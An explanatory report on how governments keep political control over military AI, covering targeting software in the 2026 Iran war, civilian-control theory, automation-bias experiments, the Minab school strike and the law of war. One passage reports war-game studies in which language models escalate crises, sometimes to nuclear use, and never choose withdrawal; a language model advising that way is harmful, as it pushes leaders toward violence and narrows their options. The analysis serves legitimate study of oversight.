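# Keeping Political Control over Military AI: Institutions, Adaptive Legal Doctrine and the Obstacles between States

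## What does political control over military AI mean?

Political control of the armed forces means that a government decides whether its forces use violence, for what purpose and within what limits, and that the forces follow those decisions. Civilian control is the democratic form of political control, in which elected officials direct the military. Some authors call political control "political primacy".

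Artificial intelligence (AI) complicates political control because software now does some of the work between a leader's decision and an attack. It sorts intelligence, proposes targets and, in some weapons, selects the target itself. The limits a leader sets must still hold when software does this work.

### A presidential pause and a targeting system

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, for example, President Donald Trump set limits on what the American military could strike. On 23 March he announced that he would order it to postpone strikes on Iranian power plants and energy infrastructure for five days, citing productive talks (Reuters, 2026). Three days later he extended the pause to 8 p.m. Eastern time on 6 April (Washington Examiner, *Trump says Iranian power plants won't be targeted for 10 days*, 2026). American forces had already bombed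 military sites on Kharg Island, which has a large Iranian oil terminal, on 13 March, but Trump said he had spared the oil infrastructure "for reasons of decency" (Fortune, 2026). Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, then announced that it had hit more than 90 military targets and preserved the oil facilities (The Algemeiner, *US Strikes More Than 90 Iranian Military Targets on Kharg Island*, 2026).

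Over the same weeks, Palantir's Maven Smart System supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*. The system analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, counts more than 1,000 targets on the first day alone.

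No president can read a list of that length item by item, so staff have to turn "no power plants until 6 April" into instructions that the system and its users can act on. They have to enter every plant as off limits, decide whether a fuel depot or a substation counts as energy infrastructure, set the hour at which the restriction lapses, and tell the officer on the night shift that a target approved yesterday is forbidden today. They may later have to reverse these changes. By 31 July the United States and Israel were planning to hit energy targets again, though without a final decision, according to CBS News' *U.S., Israel preparing to bombard energy-related targets in Iran, sources say*. These are ordinary staff tasks, but the president's meaning can get lost in any of them, even when everyone is trying to obey.

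### Why policy should rule, and how governments get obedience

In *On War* (1832), the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz gave the classic reason for letting politicians set such limits. He argued that war continues policy by other means. A state fights for a purpose beyond the fighting itself, and that purpose determines how much force is worth using and when to stop. The techniques of combat are what Clausewitz called war's grammar, but its logic comes from policy. He thought political aims should shape the plan of the war and the campaign, and often of a single battle, but not details such as where to post sentries or send patrols.

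AI targeting is hard to place on either side of that boundary. A target database lists a power plant and a radar station as the same kind of entry, but the difference matters greatly to a government in the middle of negotiations. Choosing between them is therefore a policy decision, even if it looks like a detail.

Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, made a related complaint to O'Connor: militaries deploy these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and the systems do not address whether more and faster strikes bring strategic success. In July the head of Central Command reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. In November Iran was still striking American forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. This is decent evidence that a campaign can succeed by its own measures and still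 miss its purpose. It is weaker evidence that Trump lost control, because Feldstein is criticizing leaders who mistook speed and scale for victory. Political control is about who makes the decisions, so a leader who chooses a poor strategy is still in control if the forces carry it out.

Clausewitz explains why policy should rule but says much less about how a government gets armed experts to comply. The political scientist Samuel Huntington addressed that question in *The Soldier and the State* (1957) and preferred what he called objective control. Under this arrangement, officers form a profession with its own expertise (the management of violence), a duty to society and a strong corporate identity. The government leaves military matters to them, and they stay out of politics and obey. The alternative, subjective control, draws the military into politics. A party, a class or one branch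 of government binds the officer corps to itself by appointing loyalists or imposing close restrictions, and officers obey because their interests have merged with those of the people in charge. Huntington objected that this gives power to one civilian group and erodes military expertise.

A White House meeting on 24 July 2026 looked much like the objective model, with a general giving advice and the president keeping the decision. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, raised concerns about escalating the war, as did Vice President JD Vance, according to Scripps News' *Vance, Caine raised concerns about escalating war in Iran, sources say* (2026).

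Huntington's scheme depends on a fairly clear line between political and military matters, and the Kharg Island order already shows how blurred that line can be. The scheme also depends on a profession that the government can trust. Officers swear an oath and learn obedience and restraint over a career. Their professional ethics can give the government assurance about how they use a targeting model, but little about the model itself, because it doesn't go through that process and many of the engineers who build such models work for companies outside the chain of command.

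Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) assumes less trust between civilians and the military. It borrows the principal-agent framework from economics, in which one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) who knows more about the job and may want something different. In Feaver's terms, the military "works" when it does what civilians would want if they knew everything it knows, and "shirks" when it does something else. Even a zealous general shirks by widening a war that civilians want to limit. Feaver insists that civilians have a right to be wrong, so a general who defies them for good military reasons is still shirking.

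In a stripped-down version of the model, an agent gains *g* by shirking, the government detects it with probability *p*, and the penalty is *c*. An agent who weighs only these things will work when

*p* × *c* > *g*.

A government can raise *p* by monitoring, through reports, audits, inspectors, legislators and the press, and it can raise *c* by dismissing or prosecuting people. Both take resources, so governments never monitor everything. Feaver counts even restrictive orders on the use of force as monitoring, because a commander who wants to exceed them has to ask permission, and in doing so tells the government about the battlefield.

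When the agent is software, half of the model no longer applies. A program that ranks power plants near the top of a list has nothing to gain from doing so and cannot be deterred by a penalty, so *c* has no effect on its behaviour. The principal can still monitor the software and hold to account the people who chose it, configured it and acted on its output. The software also does not request further instructions unless somebody has built it to do so.

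Political leaders need time to monitor the use of force, and delays used to give them some. *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* (Watson, 2026) lists delays, the limits of human attention, bureaucratic friction and political oversight as things that have traditionally slowed the step from possessing force to using it. Some of these brakes still operated during the US strikes on Iran. Xinhua's *US media: Trump orders pause in strikes on Iran* (Huang and Xu, 2026), relaying a report from the news site Axios, says that Trump approved the military's strike plan each afternoon for two weeks in July, and that the forces usually carried it out within hours. On 24 July he withheld approval, ending a run of 13 days of strikes. A president can keep up with one plan a day, but approving it is a useful check only if the plan shows him the choices that matter and the forces then keep to it.

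Of the two theories of obedience, Feaver's probably applies better to AI because it requires no assumption about the agent's character. Its limitation is that it treats shirking as a choice, while control over AI may weaken without anyone choosing anything.

### Operator control and legality

Political control over military AI is a broader question than whether a human controls the weapon, though that matters too and is the focus of much of the public debate. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, describes a scene in which an officer receives a target recommendation at 0247. A partner country supplied the model. A partner intelligence cell, whose members the officer has never met, spent sixteen hours piecing together the target's movements. The system reports a confidence of 0.94, the window to authorise is ninety seconds, and the legal officer has thirty of those seconds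 to give advice.

An officer who handles all this well can control one strike. Whether the government still wants strikes of that kind in that district this week is a separate question, and the officer has little time to raise it in ninety seconds. Conversely, a cabinet that sends an anti-radar drone over one stretch of coast for one night has decided where, when and against what to use force, even though no operator will pick the specific radar.

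Compliance with the law does not secure political control, and American policy already treats the two separately. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, which defines an "unintended engagement" as damage to people or objects that the operators did not mean to target. This includes civilian damage beyond what is consistent with "the law of war, ROE [rules of engagement], and commander's intent". The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, likewise requires users of such weapons to follow both the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement. A strike can therefore be lawful but still violate the rules of engagement or the commander's intent. Neither text mentions the government's own purpose by name, so that purpose can guide the use of these weapons only through the rules of engagement or the commander's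 understanding of the mission.

In an invented case set on 25 March 2026, two days into the pause on energy strikes, software recommends striking a power station that supplies an air-defence site. An officer checks the intelligence. A lawyer concludes that the station is a military objective and that the expected civilian harm is not excessive. A commander who has not heard of the pause, or who reads it as covering only civilian plants, approves the strike. People made every decision, and the strike may well be lawful, but it breaks the president's order and could wreck the talks that the order was meant to protect.

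A government can also keep political control over its forces and still break the law, if it orders an unlawful attack and they carry it out exactly as ordered.

### Three kinds of system

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that debates about "military AI" go wrong because an objection to one kind of system often does not apply to another. For political control, the useful distinction is how much each system does before a person can next intervene.

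The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Autonomous weapons are not new. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s and arguably meets the definition, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out.

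Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends on policy as well as engineering. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission on their own while a supervisor watches and can step in. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, so in practice the drones are used as semi-autonomous weapons. A change of policy could make them supervised autonomous weapons without any new parts, so the degree of autonomy is itself a decision for a government.

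A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or courses of action to a person who decides. Wood and colleagues give the example of Israel's Lavender, which is known mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Lavender scores individuals on factors such as phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address, then ranks them by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. A person still decides whether to attack, at least formally. The worry is that this person will accept the machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency known as automation bias.

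AI in command and control works at a wider scale, linking sensors, headquarters and weapons and helping to direct what goes where. For example, *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes the US Navy's Project Overmatch as aiming for a fleet in which every sensor connects to every shooter. Russia's Svod is less centralised than some of the joint networks that Western militaries have sought to build, according to an analyst cited in Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?*. A central network may give a government one obvious place to enter a restriction, but a mistake made there could spread throughout the network.

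Real products blur these lines. Maven both recommends targets and serves as a command-and-control platform. This matters because the main American policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no agreed definition, but applies only to weapon systems. Software that only recommends targets arguably falls outside the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

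### Delegation, rules of engagement and legal doctrine

Leaders direct all of these systems through written documents. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) treats strategy, doctrine, plans, rules of engagement and orders as main instruments for preparing and conducting operations.

Delegation is a grant of authority to use force within stated limits, made before the moment of use. All armies delegate, but AI makes the wording of the grant matter more, because a machine will apply it without regard to its purpose. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander approved an attack on the formation, and the Pentagon's definition of a "specific target group" does not clearly settle whether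 that approval lets the swarm hunt the scattered tanks one by one, a question that a human pilot could radio back to ask.

Rules of engagement are orders that set when, where and how military forces may use force. They reflect law, policy and military need, so they are often stricter than the law. Limits like Trump's pause belong in these rules.

Legal doctrine is a state's official interpretation of the rules that bind its forces, along with its procedures for applying them, such as a law-of-war manual or the steps of a legal review. It differs from military doctrine, which teaches forces how to fight. "Adaptive legal doctrine" has no settled definition in law. This report uses it to mean official interpretations and procedures that a government revises at set triggers as AI systems change, while the core rules, such as the ban on attacking civilians, stay fixed.

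The United States has taken a step of this kind, though through a policy directive rather than a legal interpretation. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. According to CSIS, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. But a supplier can replace the model inside a targeting system at any time, so a doctrine that adapts to systems would need reviews triggered by such changes.

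## How can leaders lose control when nobody disobeys?

A military force can depart from its government's wishes even when everyone in it obeys orders, which Feaver's model of shirking doesn't cover. AI makes this more likely because leaders may have too little time to decide, software may determine which options they see, and officers may approve its output without checking it. Automated systems on opposing sides may also react to each other before either government can intervene.

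The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven. Researchers have run experiments on how much future officers trust software, and have had language models play against each other in simulated crises. The evidence for the problem of time is mostly arithmetic, and for the problem of narrowed options it is argument and a few anecdotes.

### Too little time to decide

A leader's time to decide is whatever remains after everyone else has used theirs. If *W* is the time before a threat arrives or an opportunity passes, and *a*, *b* and *e* are the times needed to analyse the data, brief the leader and execute the order, the leader has

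*W* − (*a* + *b* + *e*).

Suppose a government has 12 minutes of warning (the numbers here are invented). Analysis takes five minutes, the briefing two and the response three, which leaves two minutes to decide. Software that cuts the analysis to one minute leaves six. AI therefore gives leaders more time if nothing else changes, but if the opponent's own software lets it attack with six minutes' warning, they have no time to decide.

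Paul Scharre describes such a spiral in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). Drone swarms present more threats than human defenders can respond to, so the defenders automate too, and eventually people have to trust software they can't effectively supervise. A government in that position can set limits only before the attack starts.

In an offensive air campaign, the attacker has more control over the pace, though surprise and moving targets can create real deadlines. The time pressure comes mainly from the number of targets. For example, if ten officers each work eight hours, they have 4,800 minutes in total. That gives them 12 minutes per target if they review 400 targets, but only 72 seconds if they review 4,000.

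An officer with 12 minutes to review a proposed strike can check the date of the imagery, look for a school or clinic nearby, compare the target with the current political restrictions and phone an analyst about anything odd. Seventy-two seconds is enough to read a summary and a confidence score, both from the system that proposed the target. The record will show that a human approved the strike in either case, but the shorter review adds almost no independent information.

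The number of missed errors also grows faster than the target list. Suppose that 5% of proposed targets are flawed, that a proper check takes the full 12 minutes, and that it catches 80% of the flaws. With 400 targets, the officers catch 16 of the 20 flawed ones and miss four. With 4,000, they have time to check only a tenth properly. If they pick that tenth at random and approve the rest unchecked, they catch about 16 of the 200 flawed targets and miss about 184, which is 46 times as many as with the shorter list.

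The officers could do better by checking the riskiest targets first, and the government could restore the original 12 minutes by assigning 100 officers. But part of the appeal of targeting software is that it needs fewer people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven system and only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. Most of those 2,000 were presumably not reviewers, but anyone who works on a target file by hand might notice a problem with it.

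### Options that never reach the leader

Even a leader with plenty of time can choose only among the options they are shown. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that commanders increasingly work with priorities set by algorithms instead of unfiltered data, and that this filtering shapes which options look feasible. Watson argues much the same and adds that formal authority can stay intact while this happens. Both are essays and neither tests the claim, but it is plausible.

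In a hypothetical case, a government wants to warn a neighbour without killing anyone. Its targeting software ranks 200 possible strikes by military value. Hitting an empty pier at dawn would send the right message, but it has little military value, so it ranks 60th. The staff brief the leader on only the top five. The leader picks the mildest of these, a radar station with a crew of nine, believing it is the gentlest strike available. Everyone did their job, but the ranking formula was the wrong choice, made months earlier by someone with a different war in mind.

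Human staffs also steer leaders through the options they present. Henry Kissinger complained in his memoirs that officials liked to give a president three options, two of them absurd, so that only the middle one was left. A president who suspects this can ask the official what the staff left out. If software chose the options, the president can find out only if somebody has kept the discarded ones and understands how the software ranked them.

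An option that nobody generated is even harder to notice. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes an exercise on 1 July 2025 in which US Army officers training as strategists used a generative AI tool to help write policy proposals for responding to a Chinese cyberattack. None of their proposals dealt with Taiwan, which the facilitator considered an obvious omission, and the tool never raised it either. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models can't reason about situations without precedent. One exercise is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially as the officers missed Taiwan too. The exercise also provides some evidence against the idea that people simply adopt what the software proposes, because the officers finished with a far less aggressive policy than the one the tool had first recommended.

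### Automation bias

Automation bias leads people either to follow a system's bad advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the system raised no alert (an error of omission).

The problem is older than modern AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. CNAS notes that people were in the loop both times, but that automation was part of the reason they didn't understand what the system was doing. Distrust of automation can also lead to deaths. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the crew had rejected the Aegis combat system's correct identification of the plane as a civilian airliner.

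Their experiment is the most direct test so far of automation bias in a military group. In May 2025, 236 of the 529 cadets invited from the US Military Academy at West Point took part. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. Each person had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

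In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer by eye, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer about half as often as the public. Across all trials in those rounds, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets did so in 3.9% (20 of 516) and the public in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). The estimates are 8.3% and 18.2% for trials with wrong advice only, adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

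Rejecting correct advice, which the researchers call algorithm aversion, was much more common, at 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures are probably too high. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice, and the researchers counted 516. So the cadet figure seems to include trials in which cadets kept a first answer that the AI agreed with. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own answer.

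The result supports the idea that training can help, though it doesn't prove that training caused the difference. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% accuracy in practice rounds against 52%. The statistical model adjusts for this but can't remove every difference between the groups, and the surveys took place three years apart. The cadets also didn't face the pressures of a wartime headquarters, where a general may be waiting for an answer and the software may have been right all week. The software's recent accuracy matters because earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its quality varies, so a better system can make reviewers less watchful.

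The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the experimenters described the source as extensively tested, but in only 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Giving more weight to a source described as better tested is sensible if the description is true, but it gives a lot of influence to whoever writes the description. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if senior officers write standing procedures instructing people to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, those officers are at fault.

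A war game at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025 was closer to how a staff works. In an early phase, one team could use Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team immediately asked for a plan and built on the answer, which ignored resource limits. Half an hour into play, the players realised that the plan was flawed, but one of them still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

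Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal and do not say how often teams behaved this way. Staffs also became attached to bad plans long before computers existed. GPT-4o is far behind the models available at the end of 2026. A newer model might well have noticed the resource limits, although the research on accurate automation suggests that the team would then have checked its output even less.

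The subjects of these experiments were cadets and staff officers, not presidents or defence ministers. Work by people in these roles eventually reaches a political leader as a recommendation, so even a sceptical leader may receive a list that nobody has checked.

### Automated systems that react to each other

Automated systems can also escalate a crisis further than either government wanted. Watson imagines a crisis in the western Pacific in which a surveillance system detects unusual fleet movements near a contested strait. Defensive software repositions missile defences and prepares options for striking first. Within minutes, leaders get a briefing with confidence scores and recommended responses, but they still cannot be sure what the other side is doing. The opponent's sensors would also detect the repositioning, and its software might classify it as preparation for an attack.

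A toy model shows why obedience doesn't prevent this. Suppose that country A's forces automatically answer each move by country B with *r* times as much force, and that B's forces answer A's with *s* times as much. After every full exchange, the level of force has changed by a factor of

*r* × *s*.

Say A's leader orders restraint and sets *r* at 0.9, while B's leader allows a slightly stronger reply and sets *s* at 1.2. The product is 1.08, so the fighting grows by 8% with each exchange and doubles after nine exchanges, or nine minutes if each takes a minute. A's software followed its orders exactly, but the fighting still grew because its course depended on the product of *r* and *s*, and A controls only *r*.

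Real forces miss, run short of ammunition and stop to ask questions, so the model exaggerates how smoothly escalation would run. But something similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. An exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading in a key futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns of a battlefield "flash crash", a term taken from that episode. The comparison is worrying mainly because two hostile armies have no equivalent of the exchange, which could pause all its traders at once.

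Researchers can now use language models to simulate whole crises without human players. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight simulated countries, all run by the same model, choose diplomatic and military actions over a series of turns. All five models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people. They had 214 national security experts play a crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the same teams. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but they differed on individual actions and could be more aggressive.

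The models in those two studies are now old. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash to play opposing leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in about 95% of the games. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated far more readily as a stated deadline approached.

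The 95% figure is not a forecast. No government is known to let a chatbot decide on nuclear use, the models faced no real consequences, and different rules or prompts might change their behaviour a great deal. The games are very weak evidence of how a real president would act, because no president took part, but they are better evidence of the advice such models might give. If staff used them to draft options in a crisis, the options might not include concessions, and a deadline could make them harsher.

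### What the wars show

The strike on a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026 is the clearest wartime example of reliance on software going wrong, though important parts of the account are unconfirmed. *Failure of Intelligence and Technology* (Kalinin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that at least 123 children died. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a UN mission put the total at 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The United States has not officially acknowledged responsibility.

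Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on AI, according to American media reports summarised in ifeng's *Pentagon investigators: a series of US errors led to the attack on an Iranian primary school* (2026). Years earlier, American intelligence had listed the site as a military facility. By 2018 commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed and recorded the change in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Palantir's Maven system to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

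If those reports are right, the staff took the absence of an alert as a sign that the data were sound. That would make Minab partly an error of omission, the kind that the West Point experiment could not measure. Outdated records could have led to the same strike in a headquarters that used paper files, so AI was probably not the whole cause. But it seems to have led the staff to believe, wrongly, that something else was checking the data.

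The inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, when EconoTimes reported retired general David Petraeus's view that a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but in a case of automation bias a human would still make the final decision. Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These changes could catch the next outdated record, but they could also give officers another reason to assume that someone has already checked the intelligence.

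In Gaza, Israel has used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations. Accounts differ on how its officers handled them. Project Ploughshares repeats reports that some decisions took as little as 20 seconds and involved little more than confirming that the person was male. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions made in seconds are probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that human commanders demanded before a strike, a level set by Israel's rules of engagement.

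Political control had weakened if officers approved targets in 20 seconds against their government's wishes, but not if those in charge knowingly accepted a higher risk of error and the force applied their threshold. In the second case, leaders got the policy they chose, however many civilians it killed. Both accounts could be partly true, since a loose threshold produces more targets and leaves less time for each.

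Radeljić (2026) makes a much stronger allegation in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*. He argues that opaque systems automate and rationalise mass killing, and that they allow a state to present civilian deaths as technical errors. The second claim deserves attention even if one rejects the first, because a government can pretend to have lost control to escape blame. But the article is advocacy, and it groups together very different technologies, including Pegasus, which is phone spyware, and Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets. It also doesn't establish how Israeli officers used Lavender's output.

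Autonomous weapons can attack without even a hurried human approval. Around the middle of 2024, Ukrainian forces reportedly sent ten drones towards Russian positions near Bakhmut in what their developer called "Terminator mode". The drones had no communications link and attacked whatever their software identified as a target. Piloted drones that flew over afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The only source for the account is the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Small Wars Journal notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it.

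Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of a drone attack. If the test happened as Kokhanovskyy says, someone with the authority to do so may have approved an exception, which would be an exercise of political control. Otherwise, a unit and a manufacturer went beyond national policy, which would be ordinary shirking in Feaver's sense. Public reports don't settle which it was. Small Wars Journal also raises the possibility that commanders gradually come to see autonomous attacks as a practical necessity and stop waiting for formal approval. Policy would then follow practice without anyone having made a clear decision.

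In the better-documented case, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent the drone to that station, and its software was to pick the exact target. The software had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building.

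The evidence that the drone chose its own target is good but indirect. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Ukrainian specialists found no control antennas in the wreckage, but they found small Nvidia computers with terrain images and code that showed what kinds of target the software could recognise. Reporters photographed the computers in two drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. However, Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and most of the technical findings come from Ukraine, a party to the war.

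Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that the operators chose a category of target and not a victim. That is only partly right if they also chose the station, because then people decided where the attack would take place. But they gave up the chance to correct it. A pilot watching a video feed might have seen the building, or the people, and turned away. There is no sign that the Russian government wanted anything different from what its operators ordered, so the case is better evidence of weak operator control than of lost political control.

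### How technology can tighten a leader's grip

The same technology can also strengthen control from the top. Kahn and colleagues describe how information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders reportedly reached them in minutes through Maven during the Iran war. A shared database can carry a new restriction to every headquarters at once and record who opened a target file and for how long. In Feaver's terms, this makes leaders more likely to detect shirking, with little effort.

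The Iran war offers some support for this view. The military followed Trump's order to spare the oil facilities on Kharg Island, and in July he could halt the strikes by withholding his daily approval. A president in an earlier century could not have managed a distant campaign so closely.

Some leaders have made tactical decisions themselves. During the Vietnam War, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers picked bombing targets in North Vietnam over lunch on Tuesdays. In *Tactical Generals* (2009), the political scientist P. W. Singer described a four-star general who spent two hours watching drone footage and then personally chose the size of the bomb. Wilcox and Metcalf see AI adding to this tendency to centralise decisions, which conflicts with the US Army's philosophy of mission command, under which commanders explain their intent and leave subordinates free to decide how to achieve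 it. According to Project Ploughshares, Russia's Svod network instead aims to let lower-level units respond faster, partly because Russian officers had been too slow to make decisions in individual engagements.

The sceptics are right that AI need not weaken political control. A government can use the hours that software saves for more careful review or for more strikes. But faster communication does not increase a leader's attention. A president who personally examines 20 targets out of 1,000 has close control over 2% of them, and may have less time to think about the rule that governs the other 980.

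## What does existing law require, and what does it leave open?

International humanitarian law covers AI in war even though its main treaties never mention it. States confirmed this for autonomous weapons in 2019 through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty forum that discusses them. The law limits how armed forces fight, and related rules determine who is responsible for violations. None of these rules specifies which government officials must decide on an attack, so a strike can comply with all of them and still bypass the political leadership.

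### One recommended strike

Suppose targeting software recommends bombing a bus depot at the edge of a town. It has detected six army lorries there in images from the previous afternoon, and it reports a confidence of 0.91. Before approving the strike, the commander must apply the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution. These rules are set out in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and as customary law they also bind states that are not party to the protocol.

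Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law, sets out the test for a military objective. The object's nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, but a bus depot qualifies only while the army uses it, so the commander needs to know whether the lorries are still there. If there is doubt about a place that normally serves civilians, the Protocol presumes that it is civilian. The score of 0.91 probably reflects how closely the shapes in the image resemble army lorries, which is different from the chance that the depot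 meets the legal definition this morning.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Say four mechanics start work at seven and the depot also repairs the town's ambulances. The commander has to consider the mechanics and, in the ICRC's view, any indirect harm that is reasonably foreseeable, such as patients who die because no ambulance comes. Software can estimate how many people are within the blast radius, but the law has no formula for weighing the mechanics' lives against the destruction of lorries, so a person has to judge what is excessive. Tribunals ask whether a reasonable commander with the same information could have made that judgment.

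Precaution requires the commander to do everything feasible to verify the target and minimize civilian harm. If a drone can photograph the depot again within 20 minutes, the commander should normally wait for the picture. Bombing at five in the morning would spare the mechanics, and hitting the lorries later on an empty road might spare the depot as well. The commander must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. On the reported facts, the strike on the school in Minab looks most like a failure to verify the target.

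"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. The pace of AI targeting makes this standard hard to apply, because an officer with 72 seconds per target could argue that a proper check wasn't feasible. But someone chose to have so many targets, and the force could have attacked fewer. The ICRC argues similarly that choosing an autonomous weapon too fast for anyone to stop doesn't excuse a commander from precautions that a slower one would have allowed.

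If the same commander instead sends out a drone for two hours to find and destroy army lorries by itself, all these judgments have to come before launch. According to the ICRC, they must cover every strike the drone might make in its area during those two hours, allowing for foreseeable changes. The ICRC considers this more manageable for tanks, radars and warships, whose military character doesn't change, than for lorries, because fleeing families drive similar ones. It considers such a weapon very hard to use lawfully against people, since a soldier can surrender or collapse from a wound within seconds. These are the ICRC's interpretations, and states disagree even about when an attack by such a weapon begins.

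Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish the concerns that the two technologies raise. A legal judgment made before an autonomous weapon is launched may be out of date by the time it strikes. When people make the judgment with decision-support software, the concern is automation bias, the tendency to trust the software too much. If they only approve what it recommends, the software is effectively an autonomous weapon.

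The terms "excessive" and "feasible" were vague long before AI. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025) calls the law's technology-neutral wording a strength, because it lets old rules apply to new weapons. That seems right, but the article also concedes that AI's speed and scale can remove people from the later stages of an attack.

### What a weapons review covers

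Article 36 of the Protocol requires each party, when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". According to Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, more than 170 states are parties to the Protocol. The United States and Israel are not, but both review their weapons, and the United States says it does so as a matter of policy. Compliance among the parties looks poor. According to a 2019 article that Buchan cites, fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews, though reviews tend to be secret and some may have gone unnoticed.

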